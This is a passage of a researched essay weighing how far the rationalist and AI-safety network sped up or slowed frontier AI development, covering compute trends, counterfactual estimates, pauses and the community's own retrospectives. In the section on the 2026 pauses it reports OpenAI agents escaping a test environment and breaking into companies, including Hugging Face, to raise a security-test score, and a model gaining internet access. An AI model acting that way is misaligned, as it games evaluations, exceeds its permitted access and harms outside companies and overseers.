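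Somebody probably would have found it, though, since any company with enough chips could have repeated the experiment. Methods also spread quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5. Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 scored only two points lower. If the computing power needed for the same performance falls sixfold a year, it should fall by a factor of only about 2.4 in half a year. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but if it is roughly right, followers need much less computing power than the general trend predicts, presumably because they know what to aim for.

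The rationalists would matter through this route only if teams that their network created or staffed developed the important methods, and rivals were slow to find or copy them. RLHF fits that description fairly well. Many of the other improvements came from people with no known tie to the network, and nobody has published a breakdown of the sixfold figure by laboratory, let alone by each laboratory's founders or funders.

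### Breaks in the trend

Investment changed most visibly after ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, four months after ChatGPT. That is growth of more than 50% a year. Cloud companies also build data centres for ordinary customers, so ChatGPT does not explain all of the growth, but they seem very unlikely to have spent this much without a popular AI product.

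Capabilities sped up too. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models' scores rose by 0.352 points a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards, though their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures. It attributes the change to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

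This break may at first have occurred only at OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024 by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, splits the trend by laboratory. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The data are sparse, as nostalgebraist admits, but they suggest that without OpenAI the frontier might have kept its old pace for another year or so. DeepSeek's quick imitation of o1 suggests a shorter delay, but without OpenAI, DeepSeek would have had no o1 to imitate.

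The sharpest break came in February 2026, when the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall about seven times faster. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses these figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the probability its models typically assign to the correct next token grew by 2% a year before the break and by 17% a year after it.

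Part of the contrast comes from how little happened before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 hardly improved on GPT-4's loss in the almost three years between them, when OpenAI's progress came mostly from later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power all at once. In that case the steep line partly reflects a backlog, and the average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying pace.

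AI may also be speeding up AI research. According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

Loss is an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. In 2026, loss may have shifted without a matching shift in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's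 loss, and that METR has only a tentative explanation. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI concedes that the sample was small.

Even a real break in the trend would not show that rationalists accelerated AI, because it would only show that progress had changed from its own past, not how it would have gone without them. Stalled pretraining, new chips and AI research assistants could all change OpenAI's rate of progress in 2026, and none of them depends on what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. Such a change would be relevant only if rationalists helped bring OpenAI into existence. A smooth trend would not rule out their influence either, because if they had been raising the pace steadily since 2010, their effect would be part of the trend and would not appear as a break.

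### From a lag to a range

Cottier's figures can still give a rough range for how much OpenAI accelerated AI by building and publishing GPT-3. Without OpenAI, the model would have been delayed until someone else made the discovery and then built it. Frontier models in 2026 would have been set back by only part of that delay.

| | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until somebody else makes the discovery | 1 month | 18 months |
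| Time to build the model afterwards | None | 12 months |
| Delay to a model like GPT-3 | 1 month | 30 months |
| Share passed on to the frontier of 2026 | One quarter | All |
| Acceleration of the frontier of 2026 | About a week | 30 months |

The waits are the two ends of Cottier's 90% interval. The lower estimate assumes that a rival had almost finished a comparable model, so it adds no time for building one, and that later developers would have made up most of the lost time. The upper estimate assumes that the rival would have discovered only the scaling laws, and would then have needed another year to build the model, the time between GPT-3 and the first similar model outside DeepMind. It also assumes that the investment boom would have started 30 months late and never caught up. If the wait was six months, building took a year and later developers made up half of the lost time, the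 estimated delay is nine months, but the one-half figure is a guess.

These numbers estimate the effect of removing OpenAI rather than the rationalists. If the absence of Yudkowsky's circle had only delayed OpenAI's start by two years, OpenAI would probably have built GPT-3 about two years late, which lowers the upper estimate to 24 months. On the wide reading, DeepMind would also be missing or late. Cottier's 18-month estimate depends on DeepMind being there to make the discovery, so the wait could have been longer, and an upper estimate of three years or more is defensible.

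The range therefore runs from about a week to about three years, and better trend data will not narrow it much. Google's internal plans from early 2020 might narrow it, if they showed how large a language model Google intended to train before it had heard of GPT-3.

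## Evidence that the same network slowed development

People in the AI safety network also slowed AI development at times. Anthropic kept its first chatbot off the market, MIRI stopped publishing most of its research, and campaigners asked the laboratories to stop training larger models. The estimates so far leave out most of these actions, but a net estimate has to subtract any delay they caused.

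Estimates of how much Anthropic sped up development already include some of that delay, because they are based on what the company actually did, including the time it waited. Subtracting the delay again would count it twice. Without the network, there would probably have been no Anthropic, and so no Claude to hold back. It would be correct to subtract the effect of a campaign that slowed other developers.

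### Claude's delayed release

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out. The company wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had chosen to use the model for safety research rather than release it, and that it began offering it once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. According to NDTV, Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that an early release could have pushed other companies into a race without proper safety checks, and that Anthropic lost its lead in the market by waiting.

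Amodei said this in the year Anthropic listed its shares, when a story of costly restraint was useful to him. But outsiders had interpreted the decision the same way by 2023, when Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, co-wrote a paper contrasting Anthropic's patience with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off.

If Anthropic had released Claude at the end of June 2022, it might have started the boom that ChatGPT started five months later. Assuming a 50% chance of that, waiting delayed the boom by an expected two and a half months. If half of that delay passed on to frontier AI development, waiting delayed the frontier by about five weeks. The 50% may be too high, because few people had heard of Anthropic.

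If Anthropic had never built Claude, OpenAI would not have heard the rumours that hurried ChatGPT's release, and might have waited for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The boom might have started more than three months later. Anthropic slowed development compared with releasing Claude at once, but probably sped it up compared with never building it.

Anthropic did not make this restraint a rule. It later told a LessWrong user that it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the best available, and that it thought Claude 3, released in March 2024, was noticeably ahead. As competition grew, it amended its core safety principle. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, chief AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf accuses Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

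### Private research and withheld ideas

In November 2018 Nate Soares, MIRI's director, announced in the institute's *2018 Update* that most of its results would stay private unless someone decided to release them. He worried that a theory of how to control AI might also show people how to build it, and he didn't think anyone could tell in advance which results would do so. Interval arithmetic, for example, is harmless in this respect because it keeps track of rounding errors and makes no calculation faster, but probability theory helped people invent the networks that recognise cats in photographs. Soares also had a reason unrelated to other developers: his researchers thought more freely when they did not have to vet every idea for danger first.

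Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had looked for foundations for AI that did not rely on the usual way of training neural networks. The policy therefore mostly kept unsuccessful research private. MIRI spent about $7.4 million that year, while the industry carried on with neural networks. Nobody outside MIRI can estimate the delay, but it was probably close to zero.

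In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, which delayed public access by nine months. The decision did not slow OpenAI's own work on larger models, which was already under way. That summer, a student named Connor Leahy trained a model of the same size and planned to release it, but changed his mind after people argued with him. Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI at the time, later wrote an essay about the decision and how hard it is to time such warnings. Willison (2024), a programmer who linked to the essay, noted that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

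Leahy later co-founded a group that released open language models, and then Conjecture, a London AI safety company. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* is meant to contain any insight that could bring AGI sooner. Staff mark every project as secret, private or public, and share secret projects only with selected individuals.

One idea Conjecture withheld was chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by asking it to write out its reasoning step by step. According to a commenter on *Seth Herd's Shortform*, the company kept it private for a month or two, while several other people thought of it independently and some of them published it. This didn't surprise the commenter, who thought any schoolteacher could have suggested it. He pointed out that capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers by more than ten to one, and thought that an idea unpublished for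 over six months usually has something wrong with it. In his view, secrecy slows capabilities by a tiny fraction and slows alignment research much more.

Christiano doubted that such secrecy was desirable. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he argued that an AI that breaks its work into steps people can understand is safer than one that does everything internally. That reasoning supports publicizing chain-of-thought prompting.

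Known cases of secrecy are a biased sample, however. People heard about Conjecture's idea because others had found it too, which makes the secrecy look pointless, but an idea that nobody else found would still be secret. A researcher who withholds an idea gets no credit for it and can't explain the sacrifice without giving the idea away. But nobody can test an unpublished idea, so its inventor may well overrate it. Declined investments leave just as little trace. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong writer, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, and outsiders know this only because he mentioned it in a comment.

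### Calls for a pause

Before 2023 the network put little public pressure on AI labs to slow down. Ngo admits in *What just happened?* that he once downvoted a LessWrong post about the community's failure to criticise AI companies, apparently because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

That changed after ChatGPT. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. A week later Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt and argued that governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing data centres.

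No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he did not attribute this to the letter. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not commit them to any specific action.

MIRI gave up on solving the technical alignment problem in time and turned to policy and public persuasion. A reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* agreed, writing, "If we can't speed up alignment work, we have to slow down capabilities work." In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the laboratories kept building AI. The call had more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

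These campaigns may have slightly helped people who wanted faster AI development. Hao describes in *Gods and Demons* how people who began by mocking effective altruism founded "effective accelerationism", a movement that treats the fastest possible progress as a moral duty. It gave investors and engineers a moral argument for faster AI, though they already had other reasons to want it.

### Altman's removal from OpenAI

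The network came closest to stopping a laboratory's leader in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The directors told him on a video call, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. Two of the four who voted to dismiss him had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of an effective altruist charity. The others were Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora.

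Whether the board meant to slow OpenAI down is disputed. It said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Hao, interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*, traced the crisis to the release of ChatGPT a year before. Willison (2023) thought Hao's article with Charlie Warzel strongly supported the theory that the two sides had fallen out over commercial speed and safety. But Emmett Shear, the board's choice for interim chief executive, said it had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Two months earlier, Shear had suggested that if AI was moving at a speed of ten, it should drop to one or two, so the directors who chose him can't have been very attached to a fast pace.

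They also asked Amodei whether he would take over OpenAI and merge it with Anthropic. He declined. A merger would have removed a competitor and might have slowed the race more than a change of chief executive.

Altman returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. OpenAI may have lost a week or two of work to the dispute. If the board had held firm, most of its researchers would presumably have continued their work at Microsoft, with plenty of computing power, after some months of disruption.

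The failed attempt to remove Altman probably left him freer. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and in May 2024 Sutskever left the company. So did Jan Leike, who led its alignment work with him and complained that safety had taken a back seat to products. But the old board's power to restrain Altman had been mostly formal. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 while those directors were in place, and a board that could not keep him out for a week could hardly have stopped him from launching a model. Any resulting speed-up can't be measured and may be zero.

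### Pacing the Frontier and the 2026 pauses

In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted the tools for use "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

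The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day.

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The network's influence is visible in the list of signatories. Nearly half worked for Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the network, including Amodei and Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander welcomed the statement as a "major landmark" and named MIRI among the organisations he trusted most. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the statement. Employees risk little by signing a petition their company endorses, so Anthropic's share of the signatories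 may reflect the company's position as much as the employees' private convictions.

Alarm at the systems themselves, which an engineer could feel without ever having heard of Yudkowsky, explains the timing better. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists the events that came before the statement. In April Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June the company called for a global pause mechanism and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a security test.

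TIME noticed that no Meta employees had signed the 2023 extinction statement. Three years later, 62 signed this one, including the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Meta had few ties to the network, so the change suggests that its employees were responding to events rather than to the arguments. The comparison is imperfect because Meta had hired heavily from OpenAI in the meantime, including the chief scientist who signed.

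OpenAI's pauses had even more direct causes. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The August and September pauses add up to about 25 days, but other work continued during the first, and OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Because Anthropic and Google carried on, the pauses probably delayed frontier development by a week or two at most.

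The network can claim a little credit even here, because its members had argued for years that a laboratory should stop when it loses control of a model. By September, the official view was close to theirs. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who was looking at his own company's models, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

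### Do the delays offset the speed-ups?

| Act | Likely delay to the most capable models |
|---|---|
| MIRI's private research, from 2018 | Cannot be estimated, probably close to none |
| Withholding GPT-2, 2019 | Close to none |
| Holding back Claude, 2022 | About five weeks, already part of Anthropic's overall effect |
| Conjecture's secrecy, from 2022 | None for chain-of-thought prompting, otherwise cannot be estimated |
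| Pause campaigns, 2023–2025 | None visible |
| Altman's removal, 2023 | A week or two at most, perhaps reversed since |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | None so far |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | A week or two at most, mostly because of the breaches |

Even if the network was fully responsible for every delay that has an estimated length, those delays total about two months. The middle estimate was that OpenAI accelerated development by nine months through GPT-3 alone. The known delays would cancel the speed-up only if its true size was near the bottom of the estimated range.

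Unrecorded restraint could be larger, but it would have to amount to nine months to close the gap. DeepMind's Chinchilla research advanced the frontier by about four months, so safety researchers would have to be withholding a little more than two discoveries of that size, and thousands of better-funded researchers would have to have missed them. A few people may have withheld something valuable, but it is hard to believe they withheld that much.

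If governments built the tools that the signatories asked for and used them to hold back every leading laboratory for a year, that delay would outweigh all the delays in the table and perhaps most of the speed-up. The network would deserve only part of the credit, because the laboratories' own accidents have also done much to persuade people.

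## How rationalists have judged their own part

Members of the AI safety network have argued publicly about their responsibility for the laboratories since at least 2021. Many worked at the laboratories or know people who did, so they can report the reasons people gave and who kept quiet. But they know no better than outsiders what would have happened without the community, and most have a reputation or a career at stake.

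### Yudkowsky on OpenAI and on himself

In 2021, in an online thread about the social status of billionaires, Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He added that nobody involved had done anything else of comparable importance, which in Musk's case would include his work on rockets and electric cars.

Speed was only part of his complaint. In remarks collected by Quotewise, he recalls a conference on the risk of AI disaster and says that "what came out of that conference was OpenAI". He presumably means the Puerto Rico conference, though the founders' emails suggest it played a smaller part in OpenAI's founding than he claims. In his view, the founders worried that a secret elite would get AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it properly. He thinks they then applied openness and acceleration to a problem for which those ideals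 were wrong.

One effective altruist soon pointed out that the condemnation applied to many people besides Musk and Altman. If OpenAI's launch did that much harm, even a small part in popularising AI safety would have done more harm than good. The argument holds if the premise is true, and it applies most strongly to Yudkowsky, since nobody had done more to popularise the subject.

Yudkowsky seems to have said much less about his own part. The profile reprinted by DT Next describes how he introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel but includes no comment from him on it. A LessWrong reader claimed that, by his own admission, he had mainly got people interested in AI, helped DeepMind and OpenAI come into existence, and made the situation much worse. Another reader only vaguely remembered something like this. Ngo's *What just happened?* lists Yudkowsky, Vassar and Karnofsky among the influential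 people who have not written a retrospective of what they did. So there is good evidence that Yudkowsky regrets OpenAI, but only hearsay that he regrets helping it or DeepMind.

Also in 2021, Alexander Berger, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, raised the charge in an interview. His organisation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. He cited the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' worry about AI was the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right or that the result was clearly bad, but he thought his movement had hardly grappled with the possibility.

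### Habryka's "quite large" effect

Habryka was more definite in 2023, though he was surer that the community had sped up AI than that this was bad. In the passage that Cowen reproduced on Marginal Revolution, he says he feels "quite uncertain" that the world would be better without the three laboratories, but that the community seems to have had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning on when advanced AI arrives.

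He gave no figure. Someone who heard him discuss the subject at an event thought he meant more than a decade, rather than six months to four years, but was not sure of having understood him. If he did mean a decade, he was probably wrong. Google had a working chatbot in 2020, and it is hard to believe that nobody would have released something like ChatGPT before 2032.

### Landau-Taylor and his readers

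Landau-Taylor made the harshest judgment in 2025, comparing the people warning of doom to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to coal plants being built. He judges them by their own standards rather than his. He sees no reason to expect AGI soon, and if it were coming soon, he would want it even sooner, before American institutions decay further.

His 2013 prediction got the direction right but not the mechanism. He and others had imagined safety researchers rushing to build AGI before a foreign project could, as in the Space Race, an idea he now calls "too grandiose". Instead, American companies competed for profit.

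He also explains why the community might have trusted itself with AI. Early rationalists believed that training in reasoning would make them unusually competent at everything, and they set up the Center for Applied Rationality to develop that training. He says it didn't work, and that they had given up the idea by about 2017. Effective altruists believed they were unusually benevolent until the police arrested Bankman-Fried in 2022. If these dates are right, the network helped start all three laboratories while at least one of these two groups still thought its own people were specially fit to run them. He gives little evidence for what people believed and when, but he knew many of them.

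When Landau-Taylor's essay appeared on LessWrong, readers criticised its dismissal of short timelines, its treatment of many groups as one movement, and its claim that delay is useful only if governments improve. Several replied that they wanted delay to allow more technical research, which accumulates whatever governments do. Hardly anyone disputed that the community had helped the laboratories. An organiser from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, found the essay's history generally accurate but complained about how it described his group.

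Some readers had different regrets. One said the community had mostly kept away from governments until two or three years earlier because it feared military AI, the outcome Landau-Taylor predicts. Another wished the community had not had that fear ten years before, because it might then have tried something better than taking its message to Silicon Valley. A third, who had kept his views on AI off the internet and talked to people privately, wrote that he might not have accomplished much, but "at least I didn't help OpenAI happen".

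### Ngo's charge

Ngo uses "pessimization" to mean producing the opposite of one's stated goals, and in *What just happened?* he applies the term to the researchers who meant to advance alignment but advanced capabilities. He compares their reasoning to that of a fund manager who believes the stock market is in a bubble but promises to stay in and sell just before it bursts. Such a manager has to predict what other investors are about to do, and meanwhile his purchases make the bubble bigger. Ngo doesn't trust himself, or almost anyone in his field, to get this right.

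One commenter objected to the word "pessimize", arguing that a group pessimizes an aim only if it leaves things worse than if it had done nothing. Without the safety community, he said, alignment would probably be in a worse state at today's level of capability. Another replied that the fair comparison is with what the same people could easily have done instead. He guessed that 90% of Anthropic's researchers were not doing alignment research, and said that most of them might be if these people had all refused to work on capabilities.

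Comparing what happened with a world that had no rationalist community shows whether the movement was worth having, while comparing it with a world where the community was more cautious shows whether its members chose well. Both comparisons are reasonable, but neither shows how much sooner AI arrived. The community could have improved alignment at every level of capability and still have left people with less time to prepare.

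Sam Marks of Anthropic reduced the dispute to a short argument. He was following much the same policy as Christiano and Leike, so if they had made things worse, he should change what he works on. He accepted that the policy was the same and said the conclusion depended on whether they had made things worse. He could think of several ways AI might be in a worse state than it is. Models could be doing far more damage, reasoning without leaving text that people can read, or useless at work whose results are hard to check, which includes much safety research.

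Ngo answered that most of this was luck. He declined to attempt the full accounting Marks wanted because he thinks nobody can reliably evaluate such counterfactuals. He would like the community to treat appeals to them as rationalisation unless the speaker has shown integrity, for instance by publicly opposing an employer. A commenter replied that he saw no great alternative to reasoning about what different actions would lead to. The commenter has the stronger argument, because Ngo's charge that safety researchers advanced the frontier is itself a claim about what would have happened without them. Ngo's rule would therefore count against his own essay.

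### The comparison with Szilard

Comparisons with the atomic bomb go back to OpenAI's first week, when Scott Alexander argued against giving AI away in an essay on Slate Star Codex. The essay included a fable in which well-meaning elites send every household instructions for building a bomb, and the world ends within days. The physicist Leo Szilard is a closer parallel for the people who warned about AI, because he foresaw the bomb and then helped bring it about.

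According to henryaj, when Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb, he at first kept his findings quiet and urged other physicists to do the same. He pressed the American government to build a bomb only once he believed that Germany was building one. henryaj thinks effective altruists skipped the secrecy, though they had no obvious rival when they began scaling up language models.

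The parallel fits Altman and Amodei best, since each had a rival in mind and decided to build AI. It fits Yudkowsky badly, because Szilard lobbied for the bomb, whereas Yudkowsky condemned OpenAI. Yudkowsky has compared himself to Szilard, but for another reason. According to DT Next, when a reporter asked whether he should worry more about the harm chatbots already do, he said this was like telling Szilard to spend all his time on the Radium Girls, factory workers poisoned by the luminous paint they used on watch dials.

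The history of the atomic bomb is also less encouraging about secrecy than henryaj suggests. In the spring of 1939 a single unwilling laboratory, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, published the kind of result Szilard wanted to withhold, and the attempt at secrecy largely collapsed.

Szilard's influence is easy to exaggerate too. The letter he helped write for Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a committee and $6,000 for experiments. The United States committed to a full effort only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Szilard was right about the physics, but Germany, the rival he feared, never came close to having a bomb, and someone else may have had more to do with the American decision. Much the same could turn out to be true of Yudkowsky and Altman.

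### Those who see less to regret

Some people dispute the facts. Tallinn's correction about DeepMind's first round, for example, reduces his share of the blame but doesn't change the larger charge that the community accelerated frontier AI development.

Others accept the facts but think rationalists made little difference. One LessWrong reader described Yudkowsky as a catalyst who slightly sped up a process that many people were already pursuing. The reader argued that without him, other founders and funders would have found one another, "perhaps a bit later or a bit less well". This view still implies a small acceleration. Another reader complained that people who argue this way treat technology as predetermined.

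An effective altruist applied the same reasoning to the benefits, suggesting that companies would have tried to understand how their models work even without a safety movement, because customers don't want a black box. On his view, the movement deserves neither blame nor credit. Someone replying to Ngo accused other defenders of "a kind of accounting fraud", in which they count the good effects of their actions as their own doing and assume that the bad ones would have happened anyway.

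One of Ngo's critics offered a different defence, arguing that somebody was always going to build AI, so it had better be people who care about the danger. If they had all stayed away, he argued, Google, Facebook and Nvidia would have carried on more slowly, and campaigners would have approached senators as complete outsiders, with no laboratory leader on record as sharing their fears. This has some support, since the heads of three leading laboratories did sign the 2023 statement on extinction. The same critic admitted that recent events had weakened the overhang argument, which he used to find extremely convincing. He no longer thought that delaying language models by four years would have made later progress much faster.

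Yudkowsky rejects this reasoning entirely. In the profile he said that some of Anthropic's employees were "noticeably better than the pack", but that this made no difference and the law should treat all the companies alike. He thinks a careful company would fail as surely as a careless one, so he sees no benefit that could make up for the lost time.

Cowen, who is not a rationalist, agrees with Habryka about the effect and is glad of it. "And remember, so often ideas lie behind technology", he wrote on Marginal Revolution. His agreement adds little evidence, because he did not test Habryka's claim. His more original point was that talk of doom helps the national security establishment, which "owns" the subject of existential threats, just as merely mentioning an issue helps the party that American voters trust more on it. He suggested that people who wanted to slow AI might do better to concentrate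 on copyright and libel.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims that AGI is near, writes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the government eventually came to believe the warnings about AGI and tried to seize the technology. If so, the warnings changed who controls AI, which could speed up or slow down its development.

### Why warnings turned into building

The belief that AGI was inevitable is the best documented explanation. Altman gave it as his reason in his 2015 email to Musk, and Anthropic's founders shared that belief. There is less evidence that it explains the release of ChatGPT. Ngo doesn't remember how the team justified the launch in terms of safety, and only expects that they thought someone else would do it if they didn't.

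He makes a good point about who that someone else was. The most likely candidates in 2022 included DeepMind and Anthropic, where other people worried about AI were using the same argument. Each group could cite the others as proof that holding back was useless, so their belief in inevitability was partly self-fulfilling. The belief also had some basis outside these groups, since Google had a chatbot team that had developed independently of the network.

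The explanation may have to be reversed for MIRI. In a discussion of Ngo's previous post, *What just happened?*, Wei Dai argued that MIRI's own strategy had been to build a self-improving AI. Other readers thought he was overstating this, at least for later years. But Yudkowsky did set out to build one in 2000, before he began warning about the dangers.

There is also evidence that rationalists were reluctant to criticise their allies. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his years there, only an endorsement of its safety team. Ngo acknowledges that few employees criticise their employer in public, but he expects more from the leader of a movement. In 2021 a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind wrote that people who had a bad impression of OpenAI from the inside felt constrained and conflicted about saying so, and that he was one of them.

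A commenter who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled that the company's policy was to discourage talk of extinction. Researchers asked about it were supposed to call it alarmism from science fiction, then steer the conversation towards health or the climate. The commenter said that changing this took months of lobbying inside the company, and that the resistance came from middle managers rather than the founders.

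Alexander and Hoffman, however, both criticised OpenAI early on. In 2017 Yudkowsky published a dialogue about a drone company whose head brushes aside worries about security, which one reader took as an allegory of the people building AGI. Safety advocates could also be rude to outsiders. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) expresses regret for how they treated LeCun, the head of Facebook's laboratory, between about 2015 and 2020. People who attacked LeCun freely were mostly gentle with Altman, which supports Ngo's view. The 2023 paper also asks for less vilification of OpenAI, so the reluctance to criticise the company had faded by then. Whether earlier criticism would have slowed OpenAI down is conjecture, and the company survived the dismissal of its chief executive with hardly a pause.

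The evidence that money and status influenced rationalists' choices comes mainly from their own admissions. Ngo says that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Jan Kulveit, who leads a small alignment group in Prague called ACS, says that at a retreat in early 2023 the group discussed giving language models a scratchpad to think on and software to help them act as agents. Its members saw that these ideas would make models more capable, so they published nothing about them and went back to theory. ACS then had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2026. Kulveit thinks that if the group had chosen otherwise, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known.

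Kulveit added that a researcher who stays away from the AI labs gets little credit, while one who joins and then resigns in protest becomes famous. He gave the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and became a prominent critic of it. Another commenter tested the idea by searching YouTube, and found many talks and podcasts by Ngo but only a couple of presentations by Scott Garrabrant, a theorist he associated with MIRI. Someone else pointed out that Garrabrant's work is very technical. Habryka replied that in his own circle, having worked at a lab counts heavily against a person.

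Other facts fit the money explanation less well. Some of OpenAI's founders could have earned far more elsewhere, and Ngo left DeepMind in 2020, when he had less money and prestige than he did later, to do conceptual research at Cambridge. Kulveit's subtler theory is that people's beliefs shift until the rewarding choice looks harmless or even helpful, and that they rarely decide to do harm for money. This is plausible but very hard to test, since a sincere person and a self-deceived one would give the same reasons. One commenter had nearly the opposite theory, that nobody wanted to lead the field, so newcomers copied what the most respected researchers were doing without understanding the reasons for it.

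### What the witnesses stand to gain

Accepting blame for accelerating AI can flatter rationalists, because it credits them with unusual ability and influence. In the comments on *What just happened?*, Ngo wrote that people who think clearly enough to take alignment seriously can produce "orders of magnitude more capabilities progress" than equally clever mainstream researchers, without even trying to. Landau-Taylor's essay similarly makes the rationalists the main characters in a history that mentions Hinton only in passing and the inventors of the transformer not at all. This emphasis is partly an honest mistake, because people in the community know much more about one another than about engineers at Google.

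Rationalists can also have a personal interest in denying that they accelerated AI development. When Christiano estimated that his work at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by only a few days, he was judging several years of his own career. Ngo gives him some credit for writing a retrospective at all, but thinks it reads like a defence. Believing that one's own laboratory is the careful one is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep working there.

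The most credible statements are those that go against the speaker's own interests. Marks and Irving both made their careers in the kind of safety work that Ngo attacks, and both admitted that it speeds up AI. Neither said how much sooner AI arrived as a result.
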